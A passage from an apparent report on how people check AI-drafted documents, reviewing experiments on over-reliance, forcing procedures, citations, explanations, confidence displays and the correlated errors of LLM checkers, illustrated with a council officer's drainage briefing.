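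*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing procedures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in that experiment. The procedures failed particularly among people low in Need for Cognition.

Most of this research concerns single decisions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that studies of over-reliance have mainly used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers. A briefing has no single answer to write down in advance, so the nearest equivalent is a short outline of the figures the officer expects and the points councillors need. The outline could also help her catch omissions, because the embankment would be on her list even though the draft doesn't mention it. It is reasonable to extend the evidence this way, but none of these experiments tested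 the use of an outline.

She should also keep the outline away from the AI until it has finished the draft. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that what clinicians tell an LLM can improve or worsen its recommendations. If the officer put her remembered figure in the prompt, finding the same figure in the draft would confirm very little.

### Giving reasons before accepting

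Another procedure requires the reader to explain why the output is acceptable or what would make it wrong. This is meant to stop readers from accepting output by default just because one click is less work than objecting.

The evidence for it is weaker than some citations suggest. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, say Buçinca's experiment showed that people over-rely less if they must consider why a suggestion might be wrong. But none of the designs in the table above asked people to do that.

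Ghosh and colleagues ran a test much closer to office work. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as tidying the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers had planted an error in each of three plans and carried it through to the draft. After reading both, one group had to say what the AI had assumed at some step of its plan. Another group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

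People who looked for assumptions accepted the faulty drafts least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed clearly from the control group. Answering both questions was no better than answering one. In the raw figures, the assumptions group judged the drafts most accurately, but after adjustment for the tasks and participants' characteristics, its odds of a correct judgement were less than half the control group's. The paper recommends the assumptions question, but this evidence seems too weak to justify adding it to every review.

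In interviews, 12 other people said the questions often sent them back to source material they had barely looked at. Requiring a reason may therefore work best when the reader can't give one without checking the source. For example, a reader can type "looks consistent" from memory but has to open the engineers' report to write "£4.2 million, page 12".

In Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures, participants rejected fewer figures when they had to type a replacement for each one they rejected. An office could instead let reviewers flag a claim with one click and ask for a page number only when they accept it. This would probably produce more false alarms, which someone would have to deal with.

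### Whether a checkpoint produces checking

A mandatory checkpoint guarantees an opportunity to check by stopping the work until a person approves it. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) examined how people regard AI output after using CoSLR, a system with such checkpoints. CoSLR helps researchers write systematic literature reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. LLMs draft the search terms, analyse the papers and write the report. The user must approve the search, choose and upload the papers, and approve the final report.

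Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried the system for about 15 minutes and then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". On a five-point scale, 22 (35%) chose 4 or 5, and 19 (30%) chose 1 or 2. People who trusted unchecked output more also tended to expect the system to save them more time.

The study didn't observe how anyone checked, so it doesn't show that a third of the users clicked through the checkpoints. Some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the three checkpoints, so they could have had high trust and still used the checkpoints carefully. The researchers also didn't measure how accurate the output was, so some of the trust may have been deserved.

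The design of the checkpoints is better evidence. A single confirmation satisfies each one, and the software can't detect whether a user spent an hour on the report or a second. So a log showing that every draft passed its checkpoint isn't evidence that anyone checked the drafts. Islam and colleagues suggest that the more consequential stages should require users to do more, such as open a cited source or check particular claims against the evidence.

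To find out whether a checkpoint works, an organisation has to plant errors in the text before it reaches the reviewer and count how many the reviewer misses. A simple experiment would compare a checkpoint where reviewers approve the text with one click to one where they must give a page reference. This would be more useful than another survey of how much people trust AI.

### Warnings and nudges

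A warning that never changes is easy to add, but people have little reason to keep reading it, and Skitka's "Verify" prompt made no measurable difference. A warning that varies with the draft might work better, because it shows people where to look.

The research group behind the earlier trial of flawed ChatGPT advice tested one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw a nudge, which tries to steer people's choices without restricting them. It had two parts:

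- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
- A numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three LLMs from different model families.

The trial's registration defines the three colours. Red meant average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green meant all three models were 100% confident, and orange meant anything in between. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

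Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The score covered the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The nudged group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016), so the benefit is probably real but could be very small.

This figure is an average over sound and flawed recommendations, so it doesn't show the effect on each kind. If the nudge changed nothing when the advice was sound, it must have added about 15 points when the advice was flawed. If red and orange lights also led physicians to reject sound advice, the gain on flawed advice was larger, but accuracy on sound advice fell. Or the nudge might have made physicians more careful with every case, adding seven or eight points on both kinds. An office where most drafts are right would get very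 different results in these three cases.

The effects of the nudge's two parts also can't be separated in this trial. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because fixed warnings have achieved little elsewhere, but that is a guess. Its value depends on whether the three LLMs detect the error, and a mistaken green light could be worse than no light. The LLMs may detect errors inserted by researchers more easily than errors made by ChatGPT, especially since one of the three was GPT-5.1.

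### Training, money and accountability

Training people before they check a draft can help a little. It reduced errors of commission among Skitka's students. Flawed advice still misled physicians who had completed what NEJM Clinician calls a 20-hour AI literacy programme. However, the study had no untrained group, so they might have done worse without the course. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which forcing procedures at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand.

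Training may need to include practice at catching errors. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with a web application containing a chatbot. An employer could build a similar exercise from its own past mistakes and show trainees afterwards which ones they missed.

Showing people their mistakes may also matter more than paying them. A small bonus alone had no clear effect in the emissions experiment, while Shaw and Nave's mix of payment and immediate feedback helped people reject wrong advice. In the wider research on paid annotators, summarised by Beck and colleagues, performance pay increased engagement in some studies but not in others, and higher flat pay did not reliably improve quality. An employer who offers a bonus should count false rejections as well as errors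 caught, or reviewers can earn it by rejecting everything.

The evidence on accountability is mixed too, as the research on pilots showed. Still, a reviewer can only answer for a check if there is a record of it. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) proposes a short one for researchers who use AI. It states the claim, its intended use, the checks performed, anything unresolved, and a decision to accept, revise, reject or defer, with a brief reason. The "defer" option helpfully lets the reader say "I don't know" without rejecting the draft. Nobody has yet tested whether keeping such records helps reviewers catch more errors.

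### Limits on volume and session length

Reviewers with too many drafts have to hurry, which seems to increase the influence of the AI's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that time pressure strengthened the influence of AI advice on final judgements in pathology. People with more professional experience relied on the advice less, though the paper notes that they may also underuse accurate advice. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit did not make people defer to the AI more, but it made it harder for them to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

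In a statistical model that adjusted for their characteristics, the people who took longer to check emissions figures missed fewer errors but wrongly rejected more correct figures. They chose their own pace, so requiring everyone to slow down might not have the same effect.

The search model from the section on how much to check gives a rough estimate of how missed errors increase with volume. If 10% of drafts contain an error, a reviewer who spends 19 minutes on each can check about 23 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day and will miss about 0.4 errors. At 10 minutes each, she can check 45 but will miss about 1.8. Roughly doubling the volume more than quadruples the number of missed errors. This assumes that she stays equally alert all day, which is optimistic.

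Limiting session length has less support. Bainbridge's half-hour figure concerns continuous watching, and none of the recent experiments discussed here varied how long people reviewed text. Regular breaks are sensible, but this evidence doesn't establish how many minutes a session should last.

### Resentment, routine and selective use

The main objection to these procedures is that people resent the extra steps, find ways around them and eventually stop noticing them. An officer who must outline every briefing may start writing the outlines after reading the drafts. If she must give a reason on a form, she can paste in last week's.

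There is some evidence that users resent these procedures. Besides the ratings in Buçinca's experiment, one of Ghosh's interviewees called the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful". But only one of the 12 preferred having no question, and 69.8% of CoSLR's users wanted more opportunities to intervene. People may welcome a check that gives them control but dislike one that only delays them. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes friction that provokes thought from friction caused by clutter or slow software. The distinction is plausible, but Buçinca's 30-second wait looked exactly like slow software and did not do significantly worse than the other two designs.

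A more serious worry is that forcing may become routine, and these studies barely address it. Participants spent about 15 minutes on Buçinca's experiment and an hour on Ghosh's. An effect seen in such short sessions may be gone after a month of daily use.

The usual reply is to add friction only to the items that need it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective designs only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. Celik and Al-Hashimi would base the depth of the check on the consequences of the decision, how well the person knows the field and how easily the decision can be reversed.

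The cost model can help a reader decide which drafts warrant an extra step. A step is worth adding if it takes fewer minutes than the rise in the catch rate multiplied by pL, the expected loss from sending the draft unchecked. In the original example pL is 60 minutes, so a five-minute outline must raise the catch rate by more than about 8 percentage points. If an error would lose ten times as much time, the threshold falls to about 0.8 points. For a newsletter where pL is 2 minutes, a five-minute outline always takes more time than it saves.

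It is safer to choose which items to check by how serious a mistake would be than by how doubtful they seem. The officer knows before she reads the draft that a mistake about an embankment would be serious. But a confident draft makes her less likely to doubt it, and a traffic light only replaces her doubt with uncertainty ratings from other models. Doubt is a good reason to add a check, but the officer should not skip one just because nothing seems doubtful.

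### An order of work

1. Decide which claims would be costly to get wrong, and use the following steps for those. Several researchers recommend this kind of selection, but the evidence is thin because none of the experiments here tested it.
2. Before opening the draft, write down the expected answers and the points it must cover, and don't show them to the AI. Experiments support answering first for single decisions, with some failures. The evidence for outlining a whole document is thin.
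3. Compare the draft with the notes and look up every disagreement in the source, without assuming that either is right. Physicians gave up correct answers, and the veterinary radiologists resisted correct advice.
4. Look up the costly claims even where the draft and the notes agree, and record the page that supports each one. The evidence is thin, and comes mainly from interviews and from the effect of making rejection laborious.
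5. Accept, revise, reject or defer the draft, and note anything unresolved. This is an untested proposal.
6. Limit the number of drafts so that there is time for these steps. Experiments with time pressure support this, but the evidence for any particular session length is thin.
7. Plant errors from time to time and promptly tell reviewers which ones they missed. Feedback combined with payment helped people solving puzzles, but the evidence for feedback alone, or for reviewing documents, is thin.

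## Choosing what the screen shows the reader

The drainage officer's software largely determines how much work it takes her to look up a claim. It could open all eighty pages of the engineers' report, show the few paragraphs closest to the claim, or show an AI's explanation of why the claim is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compared these three options in an experiment with 162 people.

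### The full text, a few passages or an explanation

The researchers took three news articles about threatened animals and had an LLM fill in five fields for each, such as the location of the study and its main finding. All the answers were accurate, so the researchers had the model write a plausible wrong version of each one. For example, it gave the location of a Scottish study as Alberta. Each participant judged 15 answers, and on average 30% were wrong.

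One group could open the full article as a PDF. A second group saw the three paragraphs that a standard search-engine method ranked closest to the wording of the answer. A third saw an LLM's explanation of the answer. The second and third groups could not open the article.

| Average per participant | Full article | Three passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgement (correct judgements only) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
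| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and the groups were about equally confident in their judgements. Only 70% of the answers were right, so people who accepted 86.5% must have accepted many wrong ones, even though the explanations look like the best choice on speed and accuracy alone.

The averages in the table are enough to estimate how many. Let m be the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and r the share of correct answers that they accepted. Then:

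acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3m

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − m)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes r and gives m = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. Putting m back into the first line gives r.

| Calculated from the reported averages | Full article | Three passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

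Irons and colleagues did not publish these percentages, but they tested accuracy on the wrong answers separately, and the result is consistent with them. People with explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the article (by 1.18 standard deviations) and people with passages (by 1.78). Both differences are very large for an experiment of this kind.

Overall accuracy hid the problem because people with explanations hardly ever rejected a correct answer. The problem would be even harder to see in an office where most drafts are right. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that the calculated rates stay the same. Readers with passages would let through about 10 errors and reject 151 correct answers, so they would be 84% accurate. Readers with explanations would let through 30 errors but reject only 18 correct answers, so they would be 95% accurate.

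At that error rate, explanations save readers 7.6 seconds per answer compared with passages, but readers miss about two more errors per hundred answers. If each false rejection takes a minute to sort out, explanations are the better choice only when a missed error wastes less than about 13 minutes. That might be true of an error in a product catalogue, but a wrong repair cost could waste ten hours.

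### Why the explanations let errors through

Irons and colleagues draw on an older distinction in automation research between automating the search for information, which usually helps people, and automating the decision, which tends to make them disengage and miss errors. A reader shown a retrieved paragraph still has to compare it with the answer, while a reader shown an explanation only has to agree with a comparison already made.

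Participants who saw explanations trusted the AI that wrote the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who saw the article and 4.3 among those who saw passages. They did not trust the explanations themselves any more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. They may have accepted more answers, concluded that the AI was accurate, and then checked less carefully, though the experiment can't establish that order.

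The prompt put the explanations at a disadvantage, however. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate". The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. The 60% therefore averages results for explanations that justified a wrong answer and some that identified the error. A model told to look for errors might have helped people much more.

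The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the data, and each had only one kind of aid, whereas a professional might read the explanation and then open the article. The researchers left out responses to articles where people had barely opened the aid, so the results describe readers who use it.

The passages worked less well for some answers. Irons and colleagues separated simple answers, such as a location, from synthesised ones, which listed several threats or summarised a finding. For simple answers, the type of aid made no significant difference to accuracy. For synthesised answers, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations and somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though the second difference could be chance. People with explanations accepted by far the most synthesised answers. People with passages accepted the fewest,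 perhaps because they rejected answers they couldn't confirm from three paragraphs. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

Passages would probably work well for checking the repair cost, since a search for "cost of repairs" should find the paragraph with £4.2 million in it. They would be less reliable for checking a sentence that sums up the engineers' view of the whole scheme. They wouldn't reveal the missing embankment warning on page 61, because the search starts from the briefing's sentences and none of them mentions the embankment. Citations, highlighting and confidence scores also attach only to text already in the draft, so the officer still needs her own list to find omissions.

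### Whether anyone opens the citations

Most AI search tools and many chatbots link to their sources, but people seldom follow the links. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places above some search results. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

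The gap between 8% and 15% may exaggerate the effect of the Overviews, because Google shows them mainly for certain kinds of search. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) got AI results for 49% of searches phrased as questions but only 4% of searches for a particular website, which people make because they mean to click on it. The 1% figure doesn't have this problem, because it covers only pages that had an Overview.

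Chatbot users look at citations more often, but still not much. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users, who had the highest rates among the systems compared, hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. People describe themselves as more careful than this. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI for *When Should I Trust This?*, and only 39 said they never verified its answers. Both findings can be true, because someone who checks one answer in fifty can still say they verify "sometimes".

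A citation can affect readers who never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions, which it answered with no citations, one or five. Some participants got citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others got random pages from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They checked citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, and the study counted hovering over the citation number to see the web address as checking.

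As mentioned earlier, Ding and colleagues found that even random citations raised trust, but they raised it less than relevant ones did. People who had looked at a random citation trusted the answer no more than one without citations, so a bad citation seems to mislead mostly those who don't look at it. By contrast, in Li and Aral's experiment with 4,927 Americans, references raised trust by about the same amount whether the links were valid, broken or invented.

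Trusting an answer is different from accepting its errors, though, and the best experiment on errors is more favourable to citations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions along with an LLM's answers, half of which were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither.

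| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| An explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Both | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Sources alone improved both rates, while explanations made people more likely to agree with the answer whether it was right or wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the gain in catching errors.

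Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the LLM was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had none. Much of the benefit seems to come from opening the source, though people who click may be more careful anyway. Still, 63% of the people who opened a source in these cases gave the wrong answer, which is worrying because the sources were real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant sources would presumably help less.

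### Putting the evidence on the same screen

People look at evidence much more often when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one about whether a windmill can ever generate the energy it took to build. Each claim came with two evidence documents on the same screen, hidden until the participant clicked on them. Only three people never opened any, and 64% opened both documents for every claim.

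The setting encouraged this, because participants had up to five minutes per claim and their whole task was to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how many more errors people caught because of it. But the contrast with the 1% of visits on Google is so large that the extra effort of leaving the page probably explains part of it.

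Even here, an explanation reduced how much people read. Without one, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% or 57% with one, depending on the type of explanation. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, and some participants then treated statistics as a sign of reliability. A screen that quotes a passage should therefore show its source. For the officer, that means showing the page number and enough of the surrounding text to include any conditions attached to a figure.

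Highlighting can help people match a claim to its evidence. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked LLM answers to arithmetic and reading questions and worked faster when highlights marked the facts the answer had taken from the question. The paper also cites earlier research in which good highlights saved time but poor ones made people less accurate.

### Highlighting the uncertain words

Some tools instead use the token probabilities described earlier to highlight the words to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The software colours "2.4" red if its probability was 40%, and leaves "repairs" plain if its probability was 99%.

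These probabilities apply to the wording, not to whether the claim is true. A model may give "repair" a low probability only because "mend" would be equally correct, and it may give a false figure a very high one. Another method has the model answer several times and marks the parts that change. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper about estimating the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that this kind of uncertainty measure is lowest for confident hallucinations, where the model repeats the same false claim every time. It also warns that readers may assume someone has checked the text that isn't highlighted.

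Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested word highlighting with 192 people, who each answered eight hard medical questions using an LLM's answers, four of which were wrong. People who saw the uncertain words in red agreed with the LLM 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% of people who saw no uncertainty information. The highlights did not make them more accurate or faster. They may have agreed more because the plain text looked safe by comparison, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

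Other studies found the opposite effect on trust. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting reduced trust in search answers, even when it included green highlights for high confidence. It also led people to click less and spend less time on the results, so lower trust didn't lead to more checking. Warren, Eser and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers. The tasks in these studies differ too much to say which effect an office should expect. This evidence doesn't support adding the highlights to a review screen without first testing them on drafts with seeded errors.

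### Confidence scores and hedged wording

A single score such as "85% confident" is simpler, but it covers a whole answer that may contain ten claims. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, a score estimated by the LLM itself made people less confident in their own answers but didn't significantly change how often they agreed with the LLM or were right. A third display gave an uncertainty score for each step of the answer. It didn't change agreement either, but people searched the web and opened links less often. They may have treated the display as a substitute for looking things up.

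Besides their survey, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each rated a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. The researchers assigned high or low confidence to both right and wrong answers.

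Answers labeled high confidence got an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5, and those labeled low confidence got 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so an arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was true. The high-confidence label raised ratings of both right and wrong answers, with no significant difference in the size of the increase. The effects are small, and participants only gave their impressions of a screenshot, so it isn't clear how many would have acted on a wrong answer.

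Interviews with eight AI users suggest why such scores are hard to use. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One said that high confidence would mean the AI had already double-checked, and added, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

A model can also express doubt in words. Villavicencio and colleagues describe earlier research in which answers beginning "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the model when it was wrong. A more impersonal phrase worked less well. Such a hedge is easy to understand in a chat but can be ambiguous in a draft. If the briefing says "The embankment may need further work", the officer can't tell whether the engineers were unsure or the LLM was. It would be safer to put the model's doubts in a margin note and keep the engineers'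 hedges in the text.

### Explanations for and against

If a one-sided explanation leads people to agree, giving reasons on both sides might help them judge more independently. Irons and colleagues suggest this as a next step, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people over-relied on an AI less when they saw reasons it might be wrong than when they saw ordinary supporting explanations.

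The closest recent test is the fact-checking experiment with evidence on the screen. One group saw explanations that justified the AI's verdict. Another saw explanations of its uncertainty, which pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted with the claim. People used a wrong verdict 39% of the time with the justifications, 32% with the uncertainty explanations and 36% with neither, but these differences were not statistically significant. Some participants liked being able to spot errors in the AI's reasoning, while one called some of the uncertainty explanations "very contradictory and confused".

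Everyone in that experiment could read the evidence, so the explanations may have had little to add. Two-sided explanations might matter more where readers can't easily access the source, as in the CSIRO experiment. But an LLM can write a plausible objection to a correct statement, so these explanations could also raise the false rejection rate.

Explanations seem to help when they accidentally reveal a problem. Some of the LLM's explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment were inconsistent. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, alongside figures that put the share near half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

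### Ready-made text and the accept button

Many writing tools put the proposed text in place and let the writer accept it with one click. Objecting takes longer because the writer has to work out what is wrong and replace it. That extra work made Beck's participants object less often.

Studies of writing show that people readily keep suggested text. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) tested a tool for answering email on a phone and found that people typed nothing to refine nearly 80% of the suggestions they accepted. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people said they often kept a suggestion because it didn't contradict what they had meant to say. That can be a sensible way to write an email, and neither finding shows how many errors got through.

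Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested whether having to give reasons helps people reject bad suggestions from an LLM. Students on a data science course wrote a short proposal, and the LLM then gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had designed four of these to be bad, for example by citing an invented theory or recommending irrelevant data. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the bad ones and 81% of the good ones. Those who also had to write a reason for each decision accepted 41% of the bad ones and 86% of the good ones.

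This is better evidence for requiring reasons than the previous section's experiment on writing plans, because the catch rate rose from 35% to 59% without an increase in false rejections. But many of the reasons were superficial, and the students did the exercise only once. They were also judging changes to proposals they had just written, so they knew the subject better than someone who opens a finished draft.

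None of these experiments isolates the effect of an accept-all button. Tao and colleagues let one group accept all the suggestions at once, as many commercial tools do, but a software error prevented those students from selecting several suggestions individually, so the comparison can't show what the button alone changed. A cautious design would let the officer reject a claim with one click and would have no button that accepts the whole briefing.

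### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos et al. (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In their experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard to do without them. People relied too much on the AI when the explanations were hard to understand, and less when a correct answer earned a larger bonus. An explanation should therefore help if it makes checking easier.

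The CSIRO result is only an apparent counterexample, because the explanations sped up decisions without making the answers easier to check. They cut the time per judgement almost in half, but people missed more than twice as many errors as they did with the full article. To check the claim that the Scottish study took place in Alberta, a reader needs something from the article to compare it with. The group with explanations had no article, so they could check the answer only against whatever facts the explanation happened to reveal. The passages did make checking easier, and readers who had them caught at least as many errors as readers with the full text.

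So the argument holds only if the explanation makes it easier to find out whether the claim is true. This risks circularity, because after any failure one could say that the explanation hadn't really made checking easier. A designer can avoid this by asking beforehand whether a reader could discover a typical error using only what is on the screen. A reader could catch a wrong repair cost if a quotation from page 12 appeared beside it, but not from a paragraph saying that the figure "is consistent with the engineers' assessment". The results on inconsistent explanations fit this account, since those readers could find the contradiction without looking elsewhere.

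If explanations with accurate quotations still lowered the catch rate, that would count against the account. The fact-checking experiment came close to testing this, because its explanations quoted or summarised evidence that people could open with one click. People read less of the evidence, but they didn't use significantly more wrong verdicts.

### How the designs compare

The rates below come from different tasks, so they are comparable only within a row. Only the rates for passages and explanations in place of the article were calculated from the CSIRO averages.

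| Design | Speed | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages instead of the full article | Faster: 33 seconds against 46 | Similar or higher: 81% against 74% | Higher: 16% against 9% | Moderate. One experiment, with less success on synthesised answers |
| LLM explanation instead of the full article | Faster: 25 seconds against 46 | Much lower: 40% against 74% | Lower: 2% against 9% | Moderate. A large effect, but the researchers prompted the LLM to justify the answers |
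| Clickable sources added to an answer | Slower | Higher: 32% against 22% | Lower: 27% against 33% | Moderate. One experiment with mostly accurate sources |
| Evidence on the same screen | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared | Good evidence that people open it, none on how many more errors they catch |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | No clear change | No clear gain, and possibly lower | Unclear | Weak. Experiments disagree |
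| A single confidence score | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Weak. One experiment on decisions, with eight questions |
| Hedged wording | Unknown | Higher with some phrases | Unknown | Weak. The effect depends on the phrase |
| Explanations for and against | Unknown | No clear change | No clear change | Weak. Everyone in the main experiment also had the evidence |
| Written reasons added to accept and reject buttons | Unknown, but probably slower | Higher: 59% against 35% | No increase: 14% against 19% | Moderate. One classroom experiment |
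| One button that accepts everything | Probably faster | Unknown | Unknown | Very weak. No clean comparison |

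## Handing part of the checking to another AI

The drainage officer could give the briefing and the engineers' report to a second LLM and ask it to look for errors. The risk depends on how much of her job the LLM takes over. It might advise her by commenting on the briefing, while she still reads everything and decides. It might select what she sees, passing most claims and sending her only the doubtful ones. Or it might replace her, so that the council sends out whatever the LLM approves. If the LLM only advises her, it can mislead her, but she may still notice an error it missed. In the other two roles, nobody checks the claims it passes.

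### Two checkers that make the same mistakes

Suppose the officer misses 20% of the errors in her briefings, and the LLM also misses 20%. If their misses are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the errors get past both. But if the LLM misses exactly the errors she misses, 20% still get through.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

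p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both miss 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

| Correlation between the misses | Errors that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.0% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 0.60 | 13.6% |
| 1 (identical) | 20.0% |

People often try to reduce the overlap by choosing a checker from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models that judged whether statements were true. In one analysis, which read the judgements from the models' internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and another way of reading the judgements slightly reversed the difference. Choosing a more accurate checker helps more. In the example, reducing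 the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint misses from 9.8% to 8.2%, but halving one checker's miss rate lowers them to 6.3%.

Adding more LLMs doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLMs from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking a claim against a source. Kohli scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. By the same calculation, adding more similar judges could never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be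 wrong together. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

The overlap may also grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

A different kind of check can help if it has enough power to change the decision. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven LLM judges with a signal from another verification procedure. This raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points when the vote was split 4–3, but changed no decisions when at least five judges agreed, because changing one vote can't overturn a 5–2 majority. An organisation worried about errors all its LLMs share should therefore let the different check stop a document by itself, instead of giving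 it one vote in seven.

### An AI that advises the reader

A person can be that different check. Complementarity means that a person and an AI make different mistakes, so together they could outperform either alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured the complementarity between people and AI, and whether AI help preserves it, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 3,957 items from eight datasets, including questions about whether an AI assistant had been deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and whether statements about a culture were true. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models' errors.

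The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters. Three raters judged each item in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. In the first condition, raters had no help. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into parts, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the rest to the rater.

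| Raters' accuracy | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Question split up by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All items, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All items, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items that model got wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Items that model got wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change on items that model got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. But a second reader is useful mainly for catching the model's errors, and the raters did much worse at this with help. Without help, they were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. Based on the figures in the table, this fell to about 7% when they saw Sonnet's candidates.

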